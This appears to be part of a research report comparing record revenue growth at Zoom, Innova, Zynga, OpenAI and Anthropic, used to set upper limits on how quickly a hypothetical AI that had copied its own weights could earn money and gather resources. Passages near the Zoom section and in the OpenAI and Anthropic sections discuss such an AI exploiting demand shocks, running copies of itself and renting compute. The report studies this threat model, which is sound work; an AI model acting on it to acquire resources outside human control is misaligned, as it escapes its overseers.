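Zoom's revenue more than quadrupled in one year, when the COVID-19 pandemic forced people to work, study and meet from home. Zoom was already a public company, so its figures for that year are recognised revenue from audited accounts. The table's figures up to 2021 come from Zoom's *Form 10-K* (2021), an annual report to American regulators, and the later ones come from the results announced in Zoom (2022) and Zoom (2026).

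| Year to 31 January | Recognised revenue | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $151.5 million | 149% |
| 2019 | $330.5 million | 118% |
| 2020 | $622.7 million | 88% |
| 2021 | $2.65 billion | 326% |
| 2022 | About $4.1 billion | 55% |
| 2025 | $4.67 billion | 3% |
| 2026 | $4.87 billion | 4% |

### How much of the growth came from the pandemic

If Zoom had grown by 88% again without the pandemic, its revenue for the year to January 2021 would have been about $1.17 billion. Its actual revenue was $1.48 billion higher, so as a rough estimate, the pandemic accounted for more than half of that year's revenue.

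The weakness of this assumption is that Zoom's growth rate had already been falling every year, and was down to 78% in the last quarter before the pandemic. On 4 March 2020, a week before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Zoom (2020) forecast revenue of $905 million to $915 million for the coming year, or growth of about 46%. The extra revenue comes to $1.74 billion when measured against the middle of that forecast. Companies often forecast cautiously to avoid disappointing investors, so the true figure is probably between the two estimates.

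Zoom's usage rose far more than its sales. Its *Shareholder Letter* (2021) gives a peak of 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and an average of 300 million in April 2020, but much of the new usage came from free accounts. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Eat, Sleep, Zoom*, revenue for February to April was $328 million, which is only 74% more than in the previous quarter.

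New customers accounted for 73% of the increase in annual revenue, and many of them were small. The share of revenue from customers with ten or fewer employees doubled to 36%, so their spending rose from about $110 million to about $950 million. Small customers, such as families and yoga teachers, subscribe online without asking for a security audit, so Zoom could add them much faster than Wiz could add large companies.

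### Why Zoom could meet the demand

Zoom had spent nine years building its business before the pandemic. Eric Yuan founded it in 2011 after helping to build Webex, an earlier video-meeting service, and running engineering for Cisco's collaboration software. Zoom first released its product to the public in 2013, according to Meritech's *Zoom IPO*. By the time it listed its shares in April 2019, it had 1,702 employees and had raised $160.5 million from venture capital firms, according to PitchBook (2019).

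The product's design also helped. Many older systems combined everyone's video in a single specialised machine with a fixed capacity. Zoom left most of the video processing to users' devices and used ordinary servers to pass the streams between them, so it could serve more meetings by adding servers.

Before the pandemic, Zoom handled paying customers' live video in its own data centres. When these ran out of capacity, Yuan told Data Center Dynamics, Amazon added 5,000 to 6,000 servers a night. Oracle (2020) reports that its cloud was supporting hundreds of thousands of simultaneous Zoom participants within hours of deployment. Zoom's costs for data centres, cloud hosting and telephone connections rose by $619 million over the year, and its gross margin fell from 81% to 69%.

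Anyone could open a free Zoom account and host group calls of up to 40 minutes, and guests could join without paying, so every meeting showed the product to possible new customers. This is called product-led growth, in which people try, buy and spread a product without meeting a salesperson. Zoom also lifted the time limit for more than 125,000 school domains, which brought in no revenue but added to its costs.

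Zoom could also sell more to organisations that already used it. It had about 81,900 customers with more than ten employees in January 2020, and any of them could extend Zoom to more staff without vetting a new supplier. Existing customers of all sizes provided 27% of the year's increase in revenue, or about $550 million.

The pandemic raised demand for video calls, but Cisco, Microsoft and Google also sold them and had far more money than Zoom. Zoom probably got so much of the new demand because of its product and preparation.

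After paying its running costs and buying equipment, Zoom had $1.39 billion in cash left from the year's operations. About $650 million of this came from a rise in payments for service it had yet to deliver, and without that rise, roughly $740 million would have been left. Zoom also raised $1.98 billion that year by selling new shares, so investors added more to its resources than customers did.

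### After the pandemic

Zoom kept its new level of sales, but its growth slowed. Revenue rose by another 55% in the year to January 2022, then by only about 19% in total over the next four years. In November 2026, Telecompaper's *Zoom sales growth remains on stable 5% trajectory in Q3* reported 4.9% growth in the latest quarter.

Zoom told investors in its 2021 annual report that user growth would slow or reverse once people returned to offices and schools, but it still hired heavily. In *A Message from Eric Yuan, CEO of Zoom*, Yuan (2023) told employees that the company had tripled in size within 24 months and would cut about 1,300 jobs, or 15% of its staff. He admitted that Zoom had not looked carefully enough at whether it was growing sustainably.

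### Innova: one very large customer

Innova Medical Group, a Californian supplier of rapid COVID-19 tests, by contrast grew from almost nothing by selling to the British government. Nobody could have sold a COVID-19 test before 2020, so this business started from zero that year. By 6 October 2020, Innova had a contract with Britain's health department (DHSC), which later extended it to buy more tests.

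Official purchase notices give the value of four Innova contracts. The largest was worth £727.6 million, and DHSC received only one bid for it. In June 2021, DHSC awarded Innova another £143.75 million after inviting bids from several kinds of test supplier (DHSC, 2021). After the Omicron variant arrived and demand for tests surged, UKHSA, the government's health security agency, signed a £322.5 million contract with Innova on 17 December 2021 and awarded it a further £215 million on 31 December without a call for competition.

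The four contracts add up to about £1.4 billion. These are contract values rather than recognised revenue, and Innova would have kept much less because it had to pay for the tests it supplied. Even so, the two December contracts, won within two weeks of each other, were together worth more than $700 million. Lovable, the fastest software company to reach $100 million in annualised sales, took eight months to do so.

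Innova could grow this fast because it had to convince only one customer, the British government, while Wiz had to win over hundreds, each with its own checks. The government wanted an enormous number of tests quickly and was willing to relax its usual buying rules. DHSC justified buying home tests from Innova without open competition by citing the national emergency, and UKHSA cited extreme urgency for the contract of 31 December.

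The government may have done some of Innova's work for it. Byline Times (2021) describes reports that DHSC repackaged tests meant for professionals to use on people with symptoms, and relabelled them as self-tests for people without symptoms. The aim was reportedly to get regulators to approve wider use as quickly as possible.

Other suppliers also benefited from emergency buying. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's contracts with Randox Laboratories Ltd* (2022) examined purchases from an established testing company. According to ICAEW's *Government handling of COVID-19 testing contracts criticised* (2022), Randox and a partner won 22 contracts worth up to £776.9 million in two years, and 60% of that value was awarded without competition. The auditors called the process inadequate.

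Sales to a single buyer depend on that buyer's policy and may have little to do with how much people use the product. The National Audit Office found in June 2021 that the UK government had lost track of 600 million of some 700 million rapid tests, according to Byline Times. A government that buys on this scale can also end a supplier's growth with one decision.

### Zynga: growth on someone else's platform

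The pandemic was a demand shock, a sudden change in what buyers want that the seller did not cause. Zynga, which made Facebook games, grew instead through a platform shift, the arrival of a new technology or distribution channel on which companies can build many new products. People already enjoyed games in 2008, but Facebook had given game makers a new way to reach them, and players could bring in their friends.

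Zynga's revenue rose from $19.4 million in 2008 to $122 million in 2009 and $598 million in 2010, according to PocketGamer.biz's *With cumulative revenue of over $1.5 billion, Zynga's doing okay*, which takes its figures from Zynga's share prospectus, *Form S-1* (2011). Revenue grew about sixfold in the first year and almost fivefold in the second. In both years Zynga grew faster than Zoom did in the pandemic, although it started from much lower revenue.

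Mark Pincus founded Zynga in 2007, and it passed $100 million in recognised revenue within three years. Slack took about as long to reach $100 million of ARR when it set its record seven years later. The fall in record times since 2016 would look less steep if lists of fast-growing software companies included games companies.

However, Facebook controlled Zynga's access to its players. Facebook accounted for "substantially all" of Zynga's $235.4 million in sales in the first quarter of 2011, according to Training the Street's *Zynga's reliance on Facebook for sales spooks some investors as IPO nears*. Facebook wanted game makers to use its virtual currency, Facebook Credits, and kept 30% of what players spent through it. PocketGamer.biz reports that Zynga was reluctant to adopt the currency.

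Vator estimates that Facebook's revenue from Zynga rose from $177 million in 2010 to $445 million in 2011. The total presumably includes advertising that Zynga bought as well as the 30% charge. The increase was more than twice Zynga's revenue in 2009.

Zynga had more bargaining power than most developers, and Facebook told investors that losing Zynga could harm its results. But even Zynga couldn't easily leave. The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that Zynga wanted to expand beyond Facebook, partly because of the 30% charge. In its *Form 10-K* for 2012, Zynga still described itself as highly reliant on Facebook, under agreements that could change.

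Demand shocks mostly help sellers who already have a suitable product or can get one quickly. A platform shift gives newcomers more time, because they can start building after it begins, but the platform's owner can later take a larger share or compete with them. The recent jump in demand for coding agents, which has helped Anthropic grow, has features of both a demand shock and a platform shift. Better models made new products possible, and developers then rushed to buy them. Some of the sellers are in a position like Zynga's. Cursor, for example, built its product around other companies' models and faces competition from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Silicon Canals.

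### Growth that depends on outside events

An upper limit on Zoom's next year of revenue, set in January 2020 from its past growth, would have been too low. Even the 149% growth of two years earlier would have given a limit of only $1.55 billion, which Zoom exceeded by $1.1 billion. Innova's contracts pose a similar problem for limits based on start-ups. Both cases count against the premise that the sample contains the fastest feasible growth, because an unusual event outside a company can push its growth past a record set in ordinary years.

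An AI could exploit such an event but couldn't control when one happens. Zoom probably knew as much as anyone about demand for video calls, yet it forecast revenue for the year of about $910 million in March 2020 and nearly $1.8 billion in June, and the actual figure was $2.65 billion. An AI that relied on the next shock might wait years for it. It could then perhaps respond faster than a company that has to hire people, by running more copies of itself. But it would still need something to sell. Zoom needed thousands of servers, and Innova needed physical tests and a company that the government could sign a contract with.

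How quickly an AI could earn money therefore depends partly on when it starts. An upper limit has to hold even in unusual years, so it must include Zoom's pandemic sales and Innova's contracts, although an estimate for a typical year should give them little weight.

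## OpenAI: from ChatGPT's launch to tens of billions a year

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its annualised revenue passed $1 billion about nine months later and reached about $50 billion three years after that. But OpenAI was already seven years old when ChatGPT came out, so its growth looks much slower if measured from its founding.

### Run rate, recognised revenue and two clocks

The $50 billion is a run rate, and recognised revenue has been much lower. OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022, according to Taylor (2023), in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is reportedly earning $80 million a month*. Revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to leaked audited accounts reported by Zitron in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash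 burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

The table below shows the run rate against both clocks. The August 2023 figure comes from Taylor, and the figures for the ends of 2023 and 2024 come from *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026). The later figures come from Epoch AI, RTÉ, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) and *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

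| Date | Run rate | Time since ChatGPT's launch | Time since OpenAI's founding in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | About $1 billion | 9 months | Nearly 8 years |
| End of 2023 | $2 billion | 13 months | 8 years |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | 25 months | 9 years |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | 32 months | Nearly 10 years |
| End of 2025 | $21.4 billion | 37 months | 10 years |
| End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | 46 months | Nearly 11 years |
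| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | 48 months | 11 years |

Some of these figures are uncertain. For example, Bend Bulletin's *Despite drama, ChatGPT maker OpenAI is growing revenue at a rapid pace* (2024) puts the run rate in late 2023 at just over $1.6 billion, not $2 billion.

Growth slowed sharply after the first year. Epoch AI fitted curves to the public reports and found that the run rate grew 13.8-fold per year between March and December 2023, and 3.2-fold per year from then to August 2025. The doubling time rose from about three months to just over seven. It was still about seven months from August 2025 to September 2026, even though OpenAI was far larger.

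OpenAI's audited accounts are consistent with a run rate that grows steadily by a factor of 3.2 each year. At that pace, a year's sales should be about 59% of the year-end run rate. OpenAI's recognised revenue was 62% of its year-end run rate in 2024 and 61% in 2025.

OpenAI may have passed $100 million a year faster than any company in the earlier table of record-holders. Epoch AI's growth rate, applied backward from $2 billion at the end of 2023, implies a run rate of about $220 million at the start of March 2023. Fortune (2024) reports that monthly revenue rose 1,700% from the start of 2023 to August 2024, when it was $300 million. That implies about $200 million a year at the start of 2023. OpenAI therefore probably passed $100 million a year within three months of ChatGPT's launch, compared with eight months for Lovable after its relaunch. Measured from its founding, OpenAI took about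 seven years.

Whether to measure from OpenAI's founding or from ChatGPT's launch depends on what the AI starts with. OpenAI spent much of the seven years between the two learning to build models that people would pay for. An AI that had copied its own weights would already have such a model, so measuring from the founding would overstate how long it needed. Measuring from the launch would understate it, because by then OpenAI also had staff, investors and a supplier of computing power.

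### What OpenAI had built by then

OpenAI had been selling access to its models since 2020 through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model for a fee per request. GPT-3, the model behind the API, was a niche product that earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year, according to You and Bye.

Futurism puts OpenAI's total expenses for 2022 at $544.5 million, including $416 million for computing and data and $89 million for staff. OpenAI therefore spent about $19 for every dollar of revenue. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI weighs raising more funding after losses doubled in 2022* (2023) links part of the loss to hiring, including the recruitment of more than 50 machine-learning specialists from Google.

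Microsoft made it possible for OpenAI to keep spending. According to Taylor, an early 2023 agreement entitled Microsoft to 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment. Microsoft also rented OpenAI the machines that ran its products. Friar writes that OpenAI depended on a single computing provider in 2023, so Microsoft was both its largest investor and its most important supplier.

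OpenAI released GPT-4, a much better model, in March 2023. Developers paid $30 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that they sent to it. Sacra's *OpenAI* reports that by October 2026 the newer GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million. OpenAI's revenue grew while its prices fell steeply, so usage must have grown much faster than revenue.

### How a free product became a brand

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free public research preview and introduced a $20 monthly subscription about two months later. ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than Instagram or TikTok had, and the attention made it the first chatbot people thought of.

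People then started using ChatGPT at work. In August 2023, nine months after the launch, OpenAI said that teams in more than 80% of Fortune 500 companies had adopted it. OpenAI launched a version for large businesses, with better security and privacy, only that week. Wiz had needed its investors to introduce it to large companies, whereas many of these companies already had employees who used ChatGPT. They would still have to vet OpenAI before signing a contract, but OpenAI didn't have to explain what it was selling.

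This was product-led growth, like Zoom's, but each free user cost OpenAI more than a free user cost Zoom. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the computing costs "eye-watering". Dylan Patel, an outside analyst, estimated that running ChatGPT in early 2023 cost $700,000 a day, according to Futurism. At that rate, a year would cost about $255 million, nine times OpenAI's 2022 revenue. A newcomer without investors could not have given the product away on that scale.

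Consumers provided most of OpenAI's early revenue. According to Fortune, the company expected ChatGPT to bring in $2.7 billion of its $3.7 billion in revenue for 2024. By late 2026, roughly one in twelve ChatGPT users paid. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November, according to Sacra, and Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) ("OpenAI is trapped in growth") reports that paying users passed 100 million in early December.

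Friar writes that nobody predicted the scale of ChatGPT's adoption, and OpenAI reached $1 billion a year in revenue sooner than it had told investors to expect. Its brand therefore owes something to luck, and an AI that planned to repeat the launch couldn't count on the same response. It would also have to compete with ChatGPT.

### Does computing power drive revenue?

Friar claims that OpenAI's revenue "directly tracks available compute", or the computing power it can use. She measures compute in gigawatts (GW) of electricity. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

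| Year | Computing capacity | Run rate | Run rate per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | About 1.9 GW | More than $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

The ratio is very steady, and Friar also says that more computing power would have brought in customers and money faster. Three yearly figures can't establish this causal claim, because any two quantities that both triple every year will keep the same ratio, whether or not one affects the other.

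There is some direct evidence that limited capacity held back OpenAI's sales. In 2023, free users sometimes couldn't get into ChatGPT when demand was high. Podcast Digest's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Friar* quotes Friar as saying in 2026 that the company still wouldn't have enough computing power that year. When demand exceeds capacity, adding computing power should increase sales fairly quickly.

But revenue also pays for computing power, and investors pay for more because they expect future revenue. Friar herself describes a cycle in which each increases the other, and says that OpenAI commits money in stages as it sees real demand. Better models could also increase both by attracting customers and investors. In either case, capacity and revenue would rise together even if OpenAI always had spare computing power.

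Much of the capacity doesn't serve customers. Microsoft's services cost OpenAI $17.2 billion in 2025, more than its revenue. Of this, $10.6 billion fell under research and development, which Zitron thinks mostly means training models, and $6 billion under the cost of revenue. If a shortage of machines for customers were the only limit, OpenAI could have moved some machines over from research, though this would have slowed progress on its next models.

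Events in 2026 also suggest that OpenAI was sometimes shorter of customers than of computing capacity. Dina reports that aggressive price cuts helped revenue recover in the third quarter, and a seller with more buyers than it can serve has little reason to cut prices unless its costs have fallen. Spending kept rising in the second half of the year, but the run rate stayed flat in October and November. Forlini reports that this was at least partly due to a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's newest model. The rise in spending is weaker evidence than capacity figures for those months would be, because higher spending doesn't always mean more working machines.

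Friar has an interest in the claim too, because OpenAI was raising enormous sums to buy computing power. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity when its revenue was about $13 billion a year. By February 2026 the company was telling investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion by 2030 (Ghaffary, 2026, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*).

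Probably, OpenAI's growth required computing power, which at times set its pace, but it also required good models and willing buyers. An AI selling its own work would also need computing power, though on a smaller scale, since it couldn't serve more customers than its rented machines could handle.

### The $70 billion that became $50 billion

In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion, but a few weeks later it turned out to be about $50 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, instead of only OpenAI's share. This was meant to let investors compare the two companies directly.

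Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 to use a model. The provider keeps $30 and passes $70 to the model's developer, which spends $40 running it.

| | Gross counting | Net counting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $70 |
| Provider's share, counted as a cost | $30 | Not counted |
| Cost of running the model | $40 | $40 |
| Left over | $30 | $30 |
| Left over as a share of revenue | 30% | 43% |

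The developer has the same $30 either way, but it looks bigger with gross counting and more profitable with net counting. Both methods can comply with American accounting rules. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Mills that the choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer and who is responsible for delivering the product.

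If the two figures cover the same period, partners were keeping about $20 billion a year of what customers paid for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could not spend that money, so the lower figure is the better starting point for a cap on its resources.

The correction still unsettled investors. Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, reports that the Nasdaq share index fell 1.25% that day, and gives the earlier figure as $68 billion. According to Huxiu, $70 billion was also the run rate that OpenAI hoped to reach by the end of 2026. By the end of November, OpenAI was about 20% behind its internal plan.

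### Losses

OpenAI has lost more money as it has grown. Zitron's figures from the accounts, in billions of dollars, are as follows.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Research was OpenAI's largest cost in 2025, but the company would have lost about $1.7 billion that year even if it had spent nothing on research. The accounts imply a gross margin of 43%. Sacra gives 33%, and puts the cost of running models for users at $8.4 billion, which is more than the total cost of revenue in the accounts. The accounts may therefore list some of that cost under another heading, such as marketing.

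The accounts also show a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025. Most of the difference between the net loss and the operating loss comes from accounting charges related to OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company, so the operating loss better reflects what the business cost to run.

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose by almost half to $10 billion, and the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. On that basis, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted loss excludes some costs, including shares given to staff. With those shares counted, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion.

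OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* ("OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year"), reports that OpenAI used only $3.7 billion of this in the first quarter, which leaves an average of almost $14 billion for each of the other three. The main reasons for the high spending were large computing contracts and work on new hardware, including OpenAI's own chip.

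OpenAI still had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, over twice its total revenue of about $39 billion since the start of 2024. It had lost money throughout that period, so the cash must have come from investors. A single funding round in March 2026 raised $122 billion, according to Sacra. The premise that revenue is at least as large as retained resources therefore fails for OpenAI unless investors' money is left out.

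OpenAI has since found it harder to raise money from investors. Huxiu reports that by early November it had raised only about $11 billion of a round already cut from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had reversed a decision to stop supplying models to Cursor. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of about $105 billion in 2027. To reach that, it would have to average more than twice its November run rate over the whole year.

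## Anthropic: record growth as its share prospectus reports it

Anthropic, founded in 2021, has grown faster than any earlier company of its size. According to Stripe, it had no revenue in January 2023. Its run rate was $87 million in January 2024 and an estimated $80 billion by the end of October 2026, a rise of about 900-fold in less than three years.

| Date | Run rate | Average doubling time since the previous date |
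|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | 3 to 3.5 months |
| July 2025 | $4 billion | 3 to 3.5 months |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | About 4.5 months |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | About 2.5 months |
| End of October 2026 | $80 billion | About 10 months |

Anthropic's revenue probably passed $100 million in early 2024, a little over a year after its first sales and about three years after its founding. Lovable took less time to reach that level after its relaunch, but Anthropic kept doubling its revenue every few months long after passing $1 billion.

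The first and last figures in the table are the least reliable. The $87 million comes from *Meet the father of Claude* on inter.capital, an investor's website, and the $80 billion is an estimate in Sacra's *Anthropic*. Growth slowed sharply even if the true figure for October was $85 billion, which would make the last doubling time less than eight months. If it was $75 billion, the doubling time would be more than 14 months.

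In the first half of 2026, Anthropic grew faster than it had forecast. The company told investors to expect second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, and the run rate reached $65 billion.

### Recognised revenue

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added its third-quarter results a week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus, so these figures deserve more trust than a run rate in a press release, although the third-quarter results are unaudited.

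| Quarter | Recognised revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | $197 million | |
| January to March 2025 | $376 million | 91% |
| April to June 2025 | $787 million | 109% |
| July to September 2025 | $1.382 billion | 76% |
| October to December 2025 | $2.040 billion | 48% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.731 billion | 132% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.555 billion | 144% |
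| July to September 2026 | $16.956 billion | 47% |

Sacra gives the 2026 figures and the totals of $4.585 billion for 2025 and $33.242 billion for the first nine months of 2026. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the 2024 figure, and Morningstar gives the one for the second quarter of 2025. Subtracting the known quarters from the totals gives the first and last quarters of 2025.

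The accounts support the reported run rates. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $67.8 billion, which lies between the July and October run rates. But Anthropic recognised only about $35 billion of revenue in the 12 months to September.

Growth had also slowed at the end of 2025, to almost the same rate as in the third quarter of 2026, but the rate then nearly tripled. If growth had stayed at or below 48% a quarter from then on, revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have been at most $6.6 billion. It was about two and a half times that. The latest slowdown is therefore weak evidence that the fastest growth is over.

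### The jump in demand for coding agents

A coding agent is an AI system that works on programming tasks, such as fixing a bug, by reading code, editing files and running tests. Anthropic released its own, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025. According to inter.capital, Claude Code reached a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion by February 2026.

You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough for much wider use around late 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the jump in quarterly growth from 48% to 132% straight afterwards. Claude Code's sales explain only part of the jump, since Anthropic's total run rate was already above $9 billion in January. But programmers also use Claude through other companies' tools, such as Cursor, which pay Anthropic for each request.

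Anthropic has since tried to repeat this success with office work. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the prospectus as saying that Claude Cowork, an agent for office tasks released in January 2026, gained users faster than Claude Code had at the same stage. But people at large companies who use Claude for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average, so they probably contributed much less to the jump than programmers did.

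### Why existing customers spend more

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from usage-based pricing and the rest from subscriptions. Under usage-based pricing, a customer that gives the model more work pays more, even if it adds no users. Agents make this effect much larger because they may call the model hundreds of times during a single task.

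In a hypothetical coding task, an agent reads 5 million tokens of code and test results and writes 100,000. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written, so the task costs $22 before any discounts. That is more than a month of Anthropic's $20 Claude Pro subscription. If a programmer gave the agent two such tasks every working day, the employer would pay over $900 a month for them.

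Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, according to Sacra. This measure normally compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, counting those who have left as spending nothing. At 900%, the group spends $9 for every $1 it spent before. Anthropic's total revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was about 13 times that of the previous 12 months. If the retention figure covers all customers over the same period, existing customers provided about 70% of the latest 12 months' revenue.

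Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from large customers. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each in the 12 months to September. They spent an average of about $2.2 million, more than four times what Wiz earned from its average customer. Roughly 40 million smaller customers spent an average of about $230.

Usage-based revenue can also fall quickly. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that businesses were becoming alarmed by their AI bills. Revenue still rose 47% the following quarter, so any backlash at most slowed the growth.

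Price cuts have a similar effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced the increase in revenue between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. According to the prospectus, Opus 5.5 also cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so customers would have to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn as much from them.

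Many customers buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud computing they already use. Anthropic counts the full amount of these sales as revenue and books the cloud companies' share as a marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

### Better models or wider adoption

Whether this growth can last depends on its source. You and Bye distinguish progress, where models become able to do more and people gain new reasons to pay for them, from diffusion, where more people and companies start using what models can already do. Diffusion slows after a few years because most of those who would benefit have already adopted the technology, while progress can keep adding revenue for as long as models improve.

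The two can also combine, if each large improvement starts its own wave of adoption. You and Bye compare the jump in demand for coding agents with the launch of ChatGPT, after which OpenAI's revenue grew rapidly for about a year and then more slowly. Growth in demand for coding agents might slow in the same way until models can do something else that many people want, such as take on very large projects.

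Some evidence suggests that new models drive Anthropic's sales. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) finds that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. But this figure overstates the effect of new models on sales, because a customer that moves the same work from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 adds to the new model's revenue without adding to demand.

The third-quarter slowdown fits the same explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it largely to disappointing models and stronger competition from OpenAI, though he also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If diffusion alone drove sales, a few disappointing models should have mattered less. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up in the fourth quarter.

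Some of Anthropic's growth came at OpenAI's expense. You and Bye therefore also find that the two companies' combined run rate rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between the start of 2026 and August, a factor of 3.5, compared with about seven for Anthropic alone. An upper limit based on Anthropic partly measures how fast one company can overtake another, which a newcomer could do even in a slow-growing market.

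Selling an AI model's work depends on keeping the model up to date. If an AI had copied its own weights, customers might pay much less for its work within a year. To keep growing as Anthropic did, it would have to improve itself or find buyers who were happy with an older model.

### What the accounts show about retained resources

Anthropic had a large net loss and positive cash flow in the first nine months of 2026. The table gives the main figures, mostly from Sacra.

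| Item | Amount | What it says about retained resources |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $33.2 billion | The most that sales could have added |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | $18.8 billion | Money no longer available, though some of it paid for new models |
| Operating loss | $1.3 billion | Costs exceeded sales, but some costs used no cash |
| Cash flow from operations | $6.6 billion | Cash the business brought in, before it bought any equipment |
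| Net loss | $104.0 billion | Very little, because most of it used no cash |
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 September | $131.9 billion | What Anthropic held, including investors' money |
| Future commitments | $895.4 billion | How much future money Anthropic has already promised to others |

Anthropic spent 57 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing. The amount rose from 48 cents in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third, mainly because the company spent $5 billion on short-term capacity. It arranges long-term capacity 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). When it needs more than it planned for, it has to rent at higher prices. An AI whose sales grew suddenly would have the same problem, and would probably have no long-term contracts.

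Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The third-quarter costs include about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity, which used no cash. Paying staff in shares is also a non-cash cost. Such costs help explain how operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over nine months in which the company made an operating loss.

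The net loss is even less informative, because it came mostly from Anthropic becoming more valuable. Anthropic had raised some of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends $100 on a note that converts into shares worth $100. If the company's value doubles, the shares become worth $200, and the company may have to record a $100 expense even though it has paid nobody. Revaluing these notes and similar instruments accounted for $94.3 billion of the nine-month net loss.

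Nolan gives Anthropic's liquidity at the end of September as $146.6 billion, including $14.8 billion that it could borrow from banks. The remaining $131.9 billion is close to the total that investors had put in, which Mowshowitz estimates at $141 billion, Sacra at about $125 billion, and PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) at $126.8 billion as of June.

On any of these estimates, Anthropic reached its current size while using up little or none of its investors' money overall. But most of its cash did not come from sales. The $6.6 billion from operations is only about 20% of revenue for the nine months and 5% of what the company held at the end of that period. As with OpenAI, revenue caps retained resources only if investors' money is left out.

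Anthropic then raised far more by selling shares to the public. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, it planned to sell about 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, with existing shareholders selling another 24 million. Two days later, it went public with a larger offering at a higher price. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), puts the base offering at about $81 billion. If the proportion of shares sold by Anthropic stayed the same, it received roughly twice as much from the offering as it had recognised in revenue since the start of 2025.

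### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic has committed to spend far more money than it holds, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest falls due from 2031 to 2045. Agreements worth $213.8 billion either let Anthropic withdraw or depend on conditions not yet met. Other deals without fixed amounts could add $150 billion to $175 billion.

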